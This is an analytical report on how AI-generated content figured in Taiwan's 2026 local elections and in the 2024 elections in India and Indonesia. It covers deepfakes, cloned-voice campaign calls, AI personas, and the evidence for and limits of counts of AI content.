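The BBC and The Reporter linked the videos to China on several grounds. Some accounts that spread them were connected to a Chinese company called Borderless, which Taiwan's security agencies had accused of influence operations. Many accounts that claimed to be Taiwanese used simplified characters, which people in Taiwan do not normally write, and most of the accounts gave a location in mainland China or Hong Kong. The accounts also posted during office hours. The connection to Borderless is the strongest evidence,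 but it covers only some of the accounts, and office hours are the same in Taipei, which shares China's time zone.

Tracing the network to the Chinese government is harder than tracing it to a Chinese company. *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation* (Hanhijärvi, 2026) describes a system involving party departments, ministries, the army and private companies, in which outsiders struggle to establish who does what. It is therefore fair to describe the network as linked to China, but saying that Beijing runs it would need more evidence.

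Taiwan's government made a separate count, telling Meta about some 260 accounts that had spread more than 2,150 AI-generated videos, mostly against DPP politicians and policies. AsiaOne's *Taiwan tells Meta thousands of China-linked accounts seek to influence elections* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the videos drew 2.35 million interactions, such as comments and shares, or about 1,100 per video. Both this count and the BBC's include videos about Shen, so adding the two totals could count some videos twice.

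Taiwanese politicians and activists used AI too. Dartmouth's *How AI-Generated Cartoons Reshaped Taiwan's 2024 Protests* (2026) reports on a study of cute AI images used as a partisan weapon within Taiwan. Mandarin Peel's *AI Slopaganda in the KMT Election* describes AI propaganda in the KMT's October 2025 election for party chair. An AI-made attack on a Taiwanese politician is therefore not evidence of Chinese origin unless something else, such as a company or payment record, connects it to China.

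### Accounts that waited

Many accounts in 2026 spent weeks or months on harmless subjects before they turned to politics. In June, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported 294 fake accounts on Threads, Meta's text platform. The accounts posed as attractive women who wanted to marry Taiwanese men. Charlene Lin (2026) wrote in *Chinese Network Launches Hundreds of Fake Dating Accounts* that the network "appears poised" to target the local elections. She made this prediction a month after the network started, based on how the accounts looked and behaved.

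In November the government told Meta about nearly 2,700 Threads accounts, almost all less than four months old. A government report on 2,400 of them sorted the accounts into 27 clusters with similar Chinese names and different numbers, which suggests somebody created them in batches. Of these, 74% listed China as their location, about 25% listed none and 1% listed Russia. The report concluded that operators "in China or Russia" had created the accounts, probably to influence the elections.

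Meta removed the accounts, many of which its systems had already disabled, but disputed their importance. It said that none of them had posted about the election and that most had no followers. A Taiwanese official had described accounts that began with topics such as fortune-telling, then one day attacked the ruling party and announced that they would not vote. Both statements could be true if the official was describing other accounts, or if Meta removed these before they turned political. But if Meta's description is accurate, the 2,700 accounts are at most evidence of preparation, and their number doesn't show how many people saw their posts.

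Other accounts, unlike those without followers, did find an audience. On 4 December, six days after the vote, CNA's *Suspected China-linked Threads accounts targeted Taiwan polls with thousands of posts* (2026) reported Doublethink Lab's findings that the suspected accounts mostly criticised the DPP and that posts from just 100 of them had drawn more than 25 million views. Repeat views make the real audience smaller, but it was still substantial.

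The research closest to AI personas is a joint project of Vanderbilt and Doublethink Lab. Barnes (2026) reported it for the New York Times four days before the election, in *Personas falsas impulsionadas por IA estão em ação nas eleições de Taiwan*. The accounts first posted about food, animals and celebrities, or shared sexually suggestive pictures, and turned to politics later. Some spent months posting AI-generated images on Instagram, then moved to political messages on Threads as the vote approached. According to webindia123's *US report flags China's use of AI personas in Taiwan's local elections* (2026), Benson saw this as a sign of patience, because the operators let the personas earn trust before using them.

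The researchers used a Vanderbilt tool designed to distinguish people from automated accounts by their wording, tone and language patterns. In October and November, it detected traditional fake accounts, AI-powered ones and mixtures of the two. The team called some of the mixtures "cyberborgs" because they combined AI-generated images with posts by human operators. Some accounts kept business hours, another sign of human staff. Some attacked the DPP for corruption, while others appeared to support it but interacted with pro-China accounts in ways that spread Beijing's arguments.

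A method that relies on language could make mistakes in both directions, because many real people now write or polish their posts with a chatbot, and an operator can edit AI text until it sounds human. The number of accounts and the error rate therefore matter, but webindia123 gives neither, nor any level of confidence for the link to China. Barnes says cautiously that groups aligned with the Chinese government are believed to control the accounts. The months of preparation on Instagram are more convincing than the wording of single posts, since ordinary users rarely behave that way in large numbers.

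Fabricated news outlets also appeared in Taiwan. A week before the vote, security officials said Beijing had set up content farms and Facebook pages, including one called WeTalk. SETN's *北京介選又出招！設內容農場、臉書粉專 冒用台灣學者名義發文* (2026) reports that these sites automatically republished stories from pro-China media and ran columns under the names of dozens of well-known Taiwanese scholars who had not written them. The officials said the operators combined AI with fake accounts to gain attention. The *Science* article mentions fabricated news outlets without giving an example, and this case occurred ten months after the article came out.

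### What AI did in each operation

In a headline, "AI" can refer to a face in a video, the text of a post, or the software that decides when an account should post, and only that software replaces the people who run a network.

| Operation | Use of AI | How the accounts ran |
|---|---|---|
| *Secret History* campaign, 2024 | Video presenters | Probably by staff, judging by posting hours |
| Terry Gou recordings, 2024 | Probably the voice | Same network |
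| Content-farm article with the stray prompt, 2026 | Rewriting text | Unknown |
| Facebook network that Meta reported, 2026 | None reported | Apparently by hand |
| "noxparable" videos, 2025–26 | Faces and invented scenes | Probably by staff, judging by posting hours |
| Nearly 2,700 Threads accounts, 2026 | None reported | Created in batches |
| WeTalk and similar sites, 2026 | Some use, role unclear | Automatic reposting, with office-hours activity |
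| Personas found by Vanderbilt and Doublethink Lab, 2026 | Images and some text | A mixture of people and automation |
| GoLaxy's system | Profiling people and writing targeted messages | Use in the 2026 elections unconfirmed |

Creating accounts in batches and reposting stories automatically are old techniques that don't require AI. The case that AI controlled accounts rests entirely on those that Vanderbilt's researchers called AI-powered, and whether any of these formed a swarm depends on how autonomous the software was. The evidence that AI produced content is much stronger, because outsiders can examine a fake face or a leftover prompt.

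### Effects and Beijing's reply

China's Taiwan Affairs Office did not answer when Reuters asked about the Threads accounts. AsiaOne notes that Beijing has long rejected accusations of interfering in Taiwanese elections. This general denial does not address the evidence about Borderless or GoLaxy. However, some of the attributions are hard to check because they come from anonymous officials whose government is the target.

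The results of the 2026 elections can't show by themselves whether the operations worked. Radio Free Asia points out that Taiwan's local elections depend mostly on domestic issues. In 2022 the DPP campaigned on resistance to Beijing and had its worst local result in years, after which Tsai resigned as party leader. A poor result for the party in 2026 would therefore not prove interference.

The accounts may have had aims beyond changing votes. One security official told Reuters that they tried to set people against each other and make them disgusted with democracy, so that they would stay at home. Experts quoted in *Tackling doubt and distrust* (Chew, 2026) argued that disinformation can damage trust in the democratic system even if it does not directly affect how people vote. Jao adds that once fakes are common, people can dismiss genuine evidence as fake, an effect researchers call the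 liar's dividend.

Suspicion of fake accounts had by then become part of the campaign. In mid-October, a Taiwanese politician suggested in a Facebook post that Shen's online supporters were paid propagandists.

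## How was AI used in India's 2024 election?

Political parties were the heaviest users of AI in India's 2024 election, and much of what they made was ordinary campaigning. In Taiwan, by contrast, the best-documented AI fakes came from a covert Chinese network. About 642 million Indians voted, in seven phases between 19 April and 1 June 2024. Narendra Modi won a third term as prime minister, though his Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) lost its majority in parliament. The main opposition party was the Indian National Congress.

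Dhanuraj, Harilal and Solomon (2024), in *Generative AI and Its Influence on India's 2024 Elections*, cite an estimate that $50 million, or about 0.3%, of the $16 billion spent on the election went on AI-made material. This is a rough figure, which Gupta and Mathews (2024), in *India's Experiments With AI in the 2024 Elections*, describe as a projection from before the vote.

Parties usually had permission from the politician or the politician's party to clone voices and faces. Other people made fakes to deceive voters, and a few covert operators worked from abroad.

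### Translated speeches, cloned calls and dead leaders

Modi usually speaks Hindi, which many voters in the south and east do not understand. In December 2023, a translation platform called Bhashini turned one of his speeches into Tamil as he spoke. His team also published AI-dubbed speeches on eight X accounts, one for each language, according to NDTV's *PM Modi's Speeches in 8 Languages, Dubbed by AI*. Listeners heard translations of what Modi had really said.

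Parties used AI on a much larger scale for phone calls. A politician talks to a camera for about 15 minutes, a firm clones the voice from the recording, and software produces a separate message for each voter, often including their name. WIRED's *Indian Voters Are Being Bombarded With Millions of Deepfakes. Political Candidates Approve* (2024) reports more than 50 million such calls in the two months before voting began. That figure comes from a large business messaging company, which profits from these calls, and it counts calls rather than people. One provider, iToConnect, reported making 25 million calls in two southern states in two weeks.

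The calls were popular with campaigns because they were cheap. iToConnect said a call by a human worker cost about 4 rupees, eight times as much as an AI call. At those rates, 25 million calls would cost roughly $150,000 with AI and $1.2 million with people.

Many voters did not know that they were hearing an AI clone of a politician's voice. The politician had agreed to the cloning, but nobody had told the voters. After earlier calls in the 2023 state elections, some visited party offices to say how pleased they were that the candidate had phoned them. Sam Gregory, who runs the human rights organisation Witness, told WIRED that "Delightingly deceiving voters doesn't excuse the deception". Some campaigns did label their clones. Dhanuraj and colleagues list a disclaimer on recordings in the voice of Arvind Kejriwal, Delhi's chief minister, who was in jail at the time. They found none on the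 personalised videos and calls that a BJP member in Rajasthan used to reach 1.2 million people.

Almost all the calls were one-way recordings. Divyendra Singh Jadoun, whose firm makes political deepfakes, also tried a version that could hold a conversation. It turned the voter's speech into text, had a language model write an answer and read the answer out in the politician's voice. Of the campaign's documented uses of AI, this was the closest to an AI agent. In a demonstration, the system responded slowly and got stuck repeating one phrase. With real voters it made things up, and in one call it spoke so loudly that it seemed to scream. Other firms also thought such calls were too unreliable for prominent clients.

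Several parties used AI to recreate dead leaders. In Tamil Nadu, AI versions of the former chief ministers M. Karunanidhi and J. Jayalalithaa, who had been rivals, appeared years after their deaths. The Congress politician Vijay Vasanth shared a video in which his late father asked people to vote for him. Consent is doubtful in such cases. The firm that made calls in Jayalalithaa's voice had her party's permission but not her family's. But probably few voters believed she was alive. In Context's *'Cheapfakes', not deepfakes, spread election lies in India* (2024), Pratik Sinha of the fact-checking site Alt News said that people recognise such videos as propaganda.

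### The actors' videos and other fakes

The best-known deceptive fakes showed the film stars Aamir Khan and Ranveer Singh criticising Modi. Both clips lasted well under a minute and ended with the Congress symbol and an appeal to vote for the party. Kalra, Vengattil and Pandya found in *Deepfakes of Bollywood stars spark worries of AI meddling in India election* that the clips had more than half a million views combined within about a week. Most of those views, 438,000, came from one post of the Singh video by Sujata Paul, a Congress spokesperson with only 16,000 followers.

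Paul knew that X had marked the clip as manipulated but left it up, saying she had thought the man was a lookalike. The post disappeared after Reuters asked Congress for comment. Reuters could not find out who had made either video, so although a party official spread one of them, the evidence doesn't show that the party commissioned it. Facebook removed copies, but at least 14 were still visible on X several days later. Khan went to the police, and Singh later filed a case too. Gupta and Mathews write that the authorities had given no official update on either complaint by September.

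Other fakes targeted particular contests. Days before Delhi voted, someone cloned the voices of Hindi news anchors to present made-up polls showing Mahabal Mishra, an Aam Aadmi Party candidate, in the lead. Another fake was a recording of a supposed phone call between the politician Swati Maliwal and a popular YouTuber about an assault Maliwal said she had suffered.

Demand for such work probably exceeded supply. Jadoun told WIRED that he had turned down more than 250 requests for unauthorised fakes. Gupta and Mathews describe requests to an AI expert for fake videos of the client's own candidate, which the campaign could use to cast doubt on any real damaging footage. This would have been a deliberate attempt to create the liar's dividend. The expert refused, but other makers may have agreed.

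### The Amit Shah video was a cheapfake

In late April a 17-second clip appeared to show Amit Shah, the home minister, promising to abolish the quotas that reserve government jobs and university places for lower castes and tribal groups. Millions of voters depend on these quotas. Alt News' *Amit Shah did not say BJP would end SC/ST/OBC reservation* (2024) traced the footage to a speech from April 2023, which somebody had edited to change whose quotas he meant. In the original speech, Shah had promised to end quotas for Muslims in the state of Telangana.

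The evidence suggests that the clip was made with ordinary editing. Context reports that the maker used basic editing tools, and it calls the clip a cheapfake. Jacob's *2024 Elections Report* (2024), an analysis for the fact-checking organisation BOOM, lists the clip among doctored videos rather than AI fakes. Even a police officer who accused a Congress worker of making it said that the worker had "cropped and edited" the video, according to The Straits Times' *India opposition social media chief arrested over doctored video* (2024).

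The BJP nevertheless complained to the Election Commission about a "deep fake and morphed" video, the news agency PTI (2024) reported. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, then added the video to its monitor of AI incidents. In the entry, *Jharkhand Congress Account Withheld Over Amit Shah Deepfake Video* (2024), the OECD says it included the video because deepfakes are products of AI systems, which assumes that the clip was a deepfake. Any count of AI interference based on that database will therefore include a video made without AI.

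Police made a similar mistake with a clip of Yogi Adityanath, chief minister of Uttar Pradesh. Fact-checkers found that its maker had spliced together parts of a genuine recording, but police called it an AI-generated deepfake. They arrested a man whose post of the clip had about 3,000 views and 11 likes. Police arrested at least nine people over the Shah video, six of them from Congress's social media teams, according to The Irish Times' *Fake videos of Modi aides trigger political showdown in India election* (2024). The authorities reacted far more forcefully to these two cheapfakes of BJP leaders than to the AI fakes of the actors. Shah's ministry controls the Delhi police, who made the most prominent arrest.

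### STOIC and other covert activity from abroad

STOIC, a political marketing firm in Tel Aviv, ran the clearest foreign operation. It used OpenAI's models to write articles and comments and to invent people of a given age, gender and location, then posted the text through fake accounts on several platforms. It focused on the war in Gaza and relations between Muslims and Jews, and mainly targeted audiences in North America and Israel. In early May 2024 it began posting English comments that criticised the BJP and praised Congress. OpenAI's *Operation "Zero Zeno"* (2024) reports that OpenAI disrupted the activity focused on India less than 24 hours after it began.

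The network attracted little or no engagement except from its own accounts. OpenAI placed it in Category 2 on a six-step scale of impact, meaning that it posted on several platforms but nobody outside the network noticeably amplified it. Meta removed 510 Facebook accounts, 32 Instagram accounts, 11 pages and a group. About 500 accounts followed the pages and about 2,000 followed the Instagram accounts. These figures come from *Adversarial Threat Report* (Franklin, Hundley and colleagues, 2024), which describes the operation's targets as mainly American and Canadian, without mentioning India. They cover the whole operation, so they can't be used to measure its Indian audience.

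The attribution to STOIC is strong because two companies with access to different account data reached it. Neither named a client. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) made the case public on 30 May, two days before the last phase of voting. The BJP called the operation a "dangerous threat" to democracy and complained that OpenAI should have spoken up sooner. BOOM's *Meta, OpenAI Combat Manipulated Content Targeting Indian Elections, Sikh Groups* reported that a BJP minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, said Indian parties were behind such interference. The posts favoured Congress, but OpenAI published nothing showing that Congress had ordered or paid for them.

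STOIC's accounts were AI personas, with text and faces generated by AI, but STOIC ran them carelessly. Some switched from Canadian to Indian politics within days, and several with the same AI-generated face replied to the same post. Neither company described software that ran the accounts on its own.

Meta also removed a network from China that posed as Sikhs in India and several other countries. It invented a protest movement called Operation K, used images that were probably AI-made or edited, and criticised the Indian government. Its pages had about 2,700 followers. Meta did not link the network to the election.

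### What people forwarded on WhatsApp

Much of India's political communication happens on WhatsApp, where outsiders can't see it. The app has more than 500 million Indian users and encrypts their messages, so the company can't read them or label the false ones. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes how parties use local organisers to pass material from a state party office down to village groups, so that one message can reach tens of millions of people within hours. WhatsApp has responded by limiting how many chats a user can forward a message to at once.

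Kiran Garimella of Rutgers University and Simon Chauchard got around the encryption by asking users to donate their messages, and published the results in Nature. An earlier draft, Garimella's *Generative AI and Political Discourse*, describes the method. About 400 volunteers from three villages in central and northern India shared over a million items from more than 1,000 groups. The researchers stored no personal information about the donors or their contacts. They selected the roughly 2,000 items from August to October 2023 that WhatsApp had labeled "forwarded many times", meaning forwarded more than five times, and examined each by hand for signs of AI.

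They found fewer than a dozen. The published version has somewhat different numbers. Gupta and Mathews give them as 500 users in Uttar Pradesh and 1,858 viral messages, of which 1%, or about 19, had AI content. If the 1,858 were a random sample, the true share would probably be between 0.5% and 1.5%.

Only some of this AI content was deceptive or political. Some users passed off AI images of a futuristic railway station as the new one in Ayodhya. One video showed a muscular Hindu monk voicing hatred of Muslims. Other items were soft pornography or inspirational clips. Deceptive AI content therefore made up less than 1% of viral messages.

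The sample was not random, however, and it has more serious problems than sampling error. The donors were volunteers, who may have withheld their most extreme groups. *Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp* (2025) reports that participants in the researchers' later collection of 5.2 million messages shared only the groups they were comfortable sharing. The sample also came from a few villages in the north, so it provides little evidence about what circulated in Tamil or Bengali. The researchers detected no AI-written text, but people cannot reliably recognise it in short Hindi messages.

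The messages in the draft are also from half a year before the first vote, so they don't cover the voting period. During the election, Garimella told Context that "maybe 1%" of the content seen by then was AI-generated, which suggests that the share had not jumped. That figure was an estimate with no published count to support it.

The study also could not have detected the largest use of AI in the campaign, which was personalised videos and phone calls to individual voters. A video made for one voter is rarely forwarded, and a phone call never enters a WhatsApp group. AI could therefore appear in only 1% of viral messages even if campaigns made 50 million calls with cloned voices.

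Garimella argues that the BJP hardly needed AI, because it already had people to write its messages and a network to spread them. Reaching people is harder than making content. STOIC, for example, could produce as many comments as it liked but had almost no audience. Older methods also produced plenty of misleading content. *WhatsApp Tiplines and Multilingual Claims in the 2021 Indian Assembly Elections* (2025) cites an estimate that up to 13% of images in large public WhatsApp groups during the 2019 election were false or misleading.

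### How many fact-checks involved AI

Indian fact-checkers also found that AI accounted for a small part of election falsehoods. BOOM published 258 election fact-checks between March and May 2024, and 12 of them (4.7%) involved AI. Jacob counts nine voice clones and three deepfakes among those 12. By contrast, 111 fact-checks dealt with old or unrelated pictures and videos that people presented as new.

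Project Shakti, a collaboration of more than 300 journalists with support from Google, found AI in 2% of the content it checked, according to the Forum on Information and Democracy's *Decryptage Analysis Deepfakes during Elections* (2024). BOOM took part in the project, so its own result and Project Shakti's are not independent.

| Count | Items examined | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Garimella and Chauchard | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages, true and false | About 1% |
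| Project Shakti | Election content that fact-checkers examined | 2% |
| BOOM, March to May 2024 | 258 election fact-checks | 4.7% |
| BOOM, all of 2024 | 1,291 fact-checks on any subject | 8.4% |

The percentages have different denominators. Fact-checkers look only at claims that seem suspicious, and they may pick AI fakes more often because these make news. They may also miss cloned voices, which are hard to detect under music or background noise. Each fact-check counts as one item, no matter how many people saw the fake.

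The counts also depend on definitions. The Deepfakes Analysis Unit, which Indian fact-checkers set up in March 2024, let the public send in suspicious recordings and asked outside experts to examine any that at least three detection tools flagged. Raina (2024), who heads the unit, reports in *Year of elections* that it saw few deepfakes but more videos with synthetic soundtracks. Raina calls some of these videos cheapfakes because the images contain no AI. If a cheapfake must be made entirely without AI, these videos count as deepfakes instead.

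Still, specialists had expected far more deepfakes. Mayank Vatsa of the Indian Institute of Technology Jodhpur, whose department built a detection tool, had prepared for 50,000 to 100,000 but processed 800 to 1,000 in three months. Over the whole year, BOOM found AI in more investment scams (14) than election claims (12).

### Campaigning or interference?

The *Science* article correctly says that India's campaign "saw deepfakes". Whether it also saw "AI-supported election interference" depends on which uses of AI the phrase covers. A translated speech is hard to describe as interference, even if the voice is synthetic. Schneier (2024), in *Indian Election Was Awash in Deepfakes*, argues that campaigns mostly used AI constructively, for normal campaign activities.

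"Interference" fits the actors' endorsements and the invented Delhi polls, because they gave voters false information that could affect their choice. It also fits STOIC's failed attempt. The cloned calls are harder to classify. The candidate had approved the message, but voters were misled into thinking they had the candidate's personal attention. That is a good reason to require a disclosure at the start of the call, but not to count the 50 million calls as AI interference. Counting them would make India look like the most heavily attacked democracy in the world, even though the calls came from its own candidates.

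### State elections after 2024

Four states and territories voted in the second half of 2024, and BOOM published 40 fact-checks on these elections. Most of the false claims it checked about the main targets again relied on old techniques, either putting real material in a false context or manipulating it. For example, a cropped video made the opposition politician Uddhav Thackeray seem to admit to eating beef.

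By the time Bihar voted in November 2025, campaigns could buy more AI-generated material for less money. Campaign teams used ChatGPT, Claude and the voice generator ElevenLabs to write speeches in local dialects and make clips for particular groups of voters, according to Briefly's *Cheap and powerful AI campaigns target voters in India*. Cloned voices speaking in dialect were most in demand. Part of this account comes from people who sell such services, and it includes no count of deceptive fakes, so it is evidence of wider use but not of more deception.

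Vatsa had suggested that convincing fakes were scarce in 2024 partly because the technology worked best in English, and good fakes in Hindi or a regional language required money and a dedicated team. If a local campaign in Bihar could order a voice in its own dialect a year and a half later, that obstacle had shrunk, and the low percentages from 2024 are a poor guide to later elections.

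## How was AI used in Indonesia's 2024 election?

As in India, parties and candidates produced much of the AI material in Indonesia's election of 14 February 2024. About 204 million people were eligible to vote for a president and for national, regional and local legislators. Prabowo Subianto, the defence minister and a former general whom critics accuse of human rights abuses, won the presidency at his third attempt with 58.6% of the vote. Anies Baswedan, a former governor of Jakarta, got 24.9%, and Ganjar Pranowo, a former governor of Central Java, got 16.5%. Prabowo's running mate was Gibran Rakabuming Raka, the son of the outgoing president, Joko Widodo (known as Jokowi).

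A national survey asked Indonesians whether they had seen and believed two deepfakes, so there is unusually good evidence of how many people they reached. About one in five voters had seen each one. Nobody has shown that these deepfakes, or the AI cartoon that portrayed Prabowo as cuddly, decided the election.

### Fake speeches, a fake phone call and a dead president

The Jokowi clip appeared on YouTube in October 2023. Rayda (2024), in *Indonesia Elections 2024*, reports that somebody used AI to make him appear to speak Mandarin in a speech he had given in English in the United States in 2015. The YouTube copy soon disappeared, but other copies spread through messaging apps, particularly among critics who wanted to portray Jokowi as too close to China.

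In November, dubbed videos showed both Prabowo and Anies giving speeches in fluent Arabic, which neither speaks. Many Indonesian Muslims associate Arabic with religious learning, so these fakes made the candidates look good. The videos carried no label, according to Astro Awani.

The most damaging fake was a supposed phone call in which Surya Paloh, the chairman of a party that backed Anies, scolded him for doing badly in the polls. It surfaced in January 2024, about three weeks before the vote. The party and Anies's campaign both denied that the call had happened. Experts found the wording and pronunciation unnatural, and fact-checkers concluded that somebody had made it with a voice generator. That conclusion is less certain than the evidence that the speeches were dubbed, because the original footage of the speeches survives for comparison. *The Spread of Hoax News Increases During the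 2024 Election* (Fajriansyah, 2024) reports that Septiaji Eko Nugroho, who heads the fact-checking organisation Mafindo, said that tools for checking AI audio gave only 70% confidence.

Golkar, a party that supported Prabowo, published a deepfake under its own name. It showed Suharto, who ruled Indonesia for 32 years and died in 2008, asking people to vote for Golkar's candidates. According to *Spread of deepfakes in Indonesia highlights need for effective regulation* (Baharudin, 2024), the party's deputy chairman, Erwin Aksa, posted the video on X on 7 January, and it had 4.2 million views within five days. Chen, of CNN, later reported more than 4.7 million. BenarNews' *Fake Suharto video fuels debate on AI use in Indonesian election campaign* reports that activists responded by asking the election commission to regulate AI.

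The like counts in this table come from Pardede and Ramailis (2025), *Visual Criminology Analysis of Political Hoax Content in Indonesia Using "AI Technology"*. Each count is for a single post and excludes likes on other copies.

| Item | Date | Maker | Known audience | Open about AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jokowi speaking Mandarin | October 2023 | Unknown | No count | No label reported |
| Anies speaking Arabic | November 2023 | Unknown | 121,000 likes | No |
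| Prabowo speaking Arabic | November 2023 | Unknown | 64,900 likes | No |
| Suharto endorsing Golkar | 7 January 2024 | Golkar | More than 4.7 million views on X | Golkar posted it openly |
| Paloh scolding Anies | January 2024 | Unknown | 386,200 likes | No, posted as a leaked call |
| Cartoon of Prabowo | Late 2023 to February 2024 | Prabowo's campaign | No separate count | Plainly a cartoon |

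### The cartoon and the campaign software

Prabowo's campaign used the image generator Midjourney to turn the 72-year-old candidate into a chubby-cheeked cartoon, which it printed on billboards and T-shirts. Supporters called the cartoon "gemoy", slang for cute and cuddly. At the final rally in Jakarta, the stadium screen switched between live pictures of Prabowo and clips of the avatar (Mietzner, 2024). Citizen Digital's *How Generative AI is transforming Indonesia's election* (2024) reports 19 billion TikTok views for posts tagged #Prabowo, a total that includes repeat views and posts without the avatar.

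Candidates also bought software to plan their campaigns. A firm called Pemilu.AI combined official statistics with interviews to work out which issues and groups a candidate should concentrate on, then suggested slogans and social media posts aimed at those groups. Candidates still had to deliver the messages themselves. The firm charged from about $1,840 for a local candidate to about five times that for a national one. Its founder told Rayda that around 700 candidates were using the software, roughly 0.2% of the more than 300,000 he said were standing.

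Nine senior campaign staff told Reuters that many of the campaigns' tools ran on OpenAI's models, according to The Star's *Generative AI faces major test in election* (2024). Prabowo and Ganjar both offered chatbots that answered questions in their names. Pancasila, the state philosophy, has five principles, but when the social media analyst Ismail Fahmi asked one of the chatbots about the seventh, it made up a sixth and a seventh.

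Anies's campaign deliberately paid human illustrators, and a wider online protest used the hashtag #TolakGambarAI ("reject AI images"). *AI and Political Campaigns in the Indonesian Presidential Election 2024* (Prawira, Asy'ari and Alawi, 2026) treats Anies's refusal to use AI images as a deliberate political position. His team told Rayda that it too used AI to map voters and plan strategy, so the refusal applied only to what the public saw.

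### Did AI change the work of buzzers?

Indonesian politicians paid for online support well before ChatGPT, and Oxford has listed the country among those with cyber troops since 2019. People paid to post large volumes of political material are known as buzzers. Monash University's *Deepfakes, Trolls, and Cybertroopers* describes "a swarm of buzzers" at work before the vote, referring to people rather than AI agents.

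AI could clearly make buzzers faster. Fahmi pointed out that one prompt can now produce hundreds of comments within seconds. But he was describing what the tools can do, and nobody seems to have counted how many buzzers used them.

In *Indonesia's election year*, Sastramidjaja reports that buzzers still bombarded X with ready-made messages and were easy to spot. This suggests that many were still copying and pasting, but the evidence is weak because observers would have missed the buzzers who used AI well. On TikTok, paid and spontaneous support were harder to tell apart, partly because ordinary users joined in the campaign's trends.

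Septiaji saw a different change, from buzzers' text posts to channels that make misleading videos. He said one account could make four or five a day, while fact-checkers could handle only 400 to 500 stories a month. At that rate, ten accounts could use ordinary editing to make at least 1,200 videos a month, more than twice what the fact-checkers could examine.

### How many hoaxes involved AI?

Mafindo found 1,292 political hoaxes in 2023, compared with 644 in 2019, the year of the previous presidential election. It found another 214 in January 2024. Rumah Pemilu's *Disinformation Turbulence Ahead of the 2024 Elections* (2024) gives these totals but not the number of hoaxes that involved AI, so they don't show whether AI caused the increase. Mafindo found 2,298 hoaxes on all subjects in 2020, before current AI tools existed.

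Pardede and Ramailis came closer to counting AI fakes. They searched Mafindo's fact-checking site for the term "artificial intelligence" in English and Indonesian and found 91 items, many of them irrelevant. They then kept political fakes from January 2023 to September 2024 whose posts had at least 150 likes and 50 shares. Six remained, three of which appeared after the election.

Three is too low a total for the campaign, because the Jokowi clip and the Suharto video are not among the six and the search could have missed articles that used only the word "deepfake". Still, even if all 91 items were AI fakes from 2023, they would be less than 4% of the 2,330 hoaxes Mafindo found that year. Prawira and colleagues examined 124 pieces of campaign material, but they chose popular posts and included human-drawn posters, so 124 is not a count of AI content either.

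### What voters saw and believed

The survey was a joint project of the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore and the pollster Lembaga Survei Indonesia. Interviewers met 2,020 voters face to face, and spoke to 1,919 of them both before the campaign, in November 2023, and near its end, in February 2024. In February they played two of the deepfakes and asked whether people had come across them before and thought the events were real. Muhtadi and Wihardja (2024), in *Deepfakes and Selective Belief*, give the results:

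| Deepfake | Had seen or heard it before | Believed it | Doubted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paloh scolding Anies | 23.2% | 17.6% | 68.4% |
| Prabowo speaking Arabic | 18.6% | 28.2% | 60.4% |

If the sample represents the electorate, about 47 million people had come across the Paloh call. This estimate relies on people's memory, and some may have confused the recording with news reports about it. The belief figures include people who first saw the fake when an interviewer showed it to them. At most 18.6% of voters had both seen the Arabic video before the interview and believed it, so the 28% belief figure doesn't measure how many voters it deceived during the campaign.

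Fulcrum's *Election Integrity in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary on the same survey, adds that 14.5% thought the Suharto speech was authentic, although he had been dead for 15 years. It also concludes that most people could identify deepfakes. This may overstate their ability, because people who distrust every political video would have given the same answers. Including a genuine clip would have helped to separate the two groups.

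People's loyalties affected what they believed. The more inclined someone was in November to vote for Anies, the less likely they were in February to believe that Paloh had scolded him. The recording surfaced only in January, so it can't have caused the November preference. It probably took few votes from Anies, since his supporters were the least likely to believe it.

Muhtadi and Wihardja apply the same reasoning to the Arabic speech, but that video was circulating before the first interviews. Mafindo's site had debunked it by 11 November, and the interviews began on 17 November. Some respondents could have seen the video and come to like Prabowo more before they were asked about their preferences. The link between loyalty and belief was also statistically weaker for this video.

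Political stories that did not rely on AI could reach more people. Jokowi's brother-in-law was chief justice when the court allowed Gibran to stand. About 48% of respondents had heard that nepotism influenced the ruling, and 31% believed it.

### Did the avatar help Prabowo win?

The softer image probably helped. About 66% of voters under 26 chose Prabowo, according to an exit poll that Sumaktoyo cites. Rappler (2024) notes that younger voters knew him as a "cuddly grandpa", while older ones remembered his record under Suharto. But the new image also relied on a dance and a catchy song, and an illustrator could have drawn the cartoon. Even if the makeover won votes, AI may have contributed little to its success.

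Most researchers give more weight to Jokowi, whose approval rating stayed above 75%. Fulcrum's *Assessing Prabowo-Gibran's Victory*, which uses an exit poll of 2,975 voters, calls Jokowi's popularity the dominant factor and Prabowo's friendlier image another major one. ANU Reporter's *Explaining the Prabowo landslide* stresses how Jokowi used his office, including to distribute large amounts of welfare aid in Central and East Java. In the exit poll, aid recipients were spread fairly evenly among the three candidates' supporters, but they approved of Jokowi more, which may have helped Prabowo indirectly.

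Fulcrum's *The "Jokowi Factor"* argues from timing. Prabowo spent about $550,000 on Meta advertising between August and October 2023 and was still almost level with Ganjar. His support then rose from 35.9% in late October to 45.6% in December, after Gibran had joined the ticket. This is good evidence that the earlier advertising had not been enough. It is weaker evidence about the avatar's effect, because the avatar posts that Prawira and colleagues collected date from December onwards. The Jakarta Post's *Prabowo-Gibran team says AI characters used in campaign ad* (2023) dates from late November. Gibran joined the ticket and the AI images appeared at about the same time, so national polls can't separate their effects.

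By a rough estimate, Prabowo would have had a majority even without his youngest voters. If voters under 26 made up 28% of the electorate, about Generation Z's share of the ISEAS survey, he must have won about 56% of everyone else. Older people saw the billboards too, so this doesn't rule out an effect on them. Sastramidjaja also cites a survey in which Generation Z's swing voters leaned towards Anies, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the cartoon won over undecided young people.

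Analysts disagree even about whether the image lasted. Fahmi said public feeling about it plummeted after Prabowo lost his temper in the debates. Fulcrum's exit-poll analysis found that his team recast one debate as bullying, which brought him sympathy and millions of new followers. Nobody seems to have tested the avatar in an experiment, so its effect on votes is unknown.

### What the rules allowed

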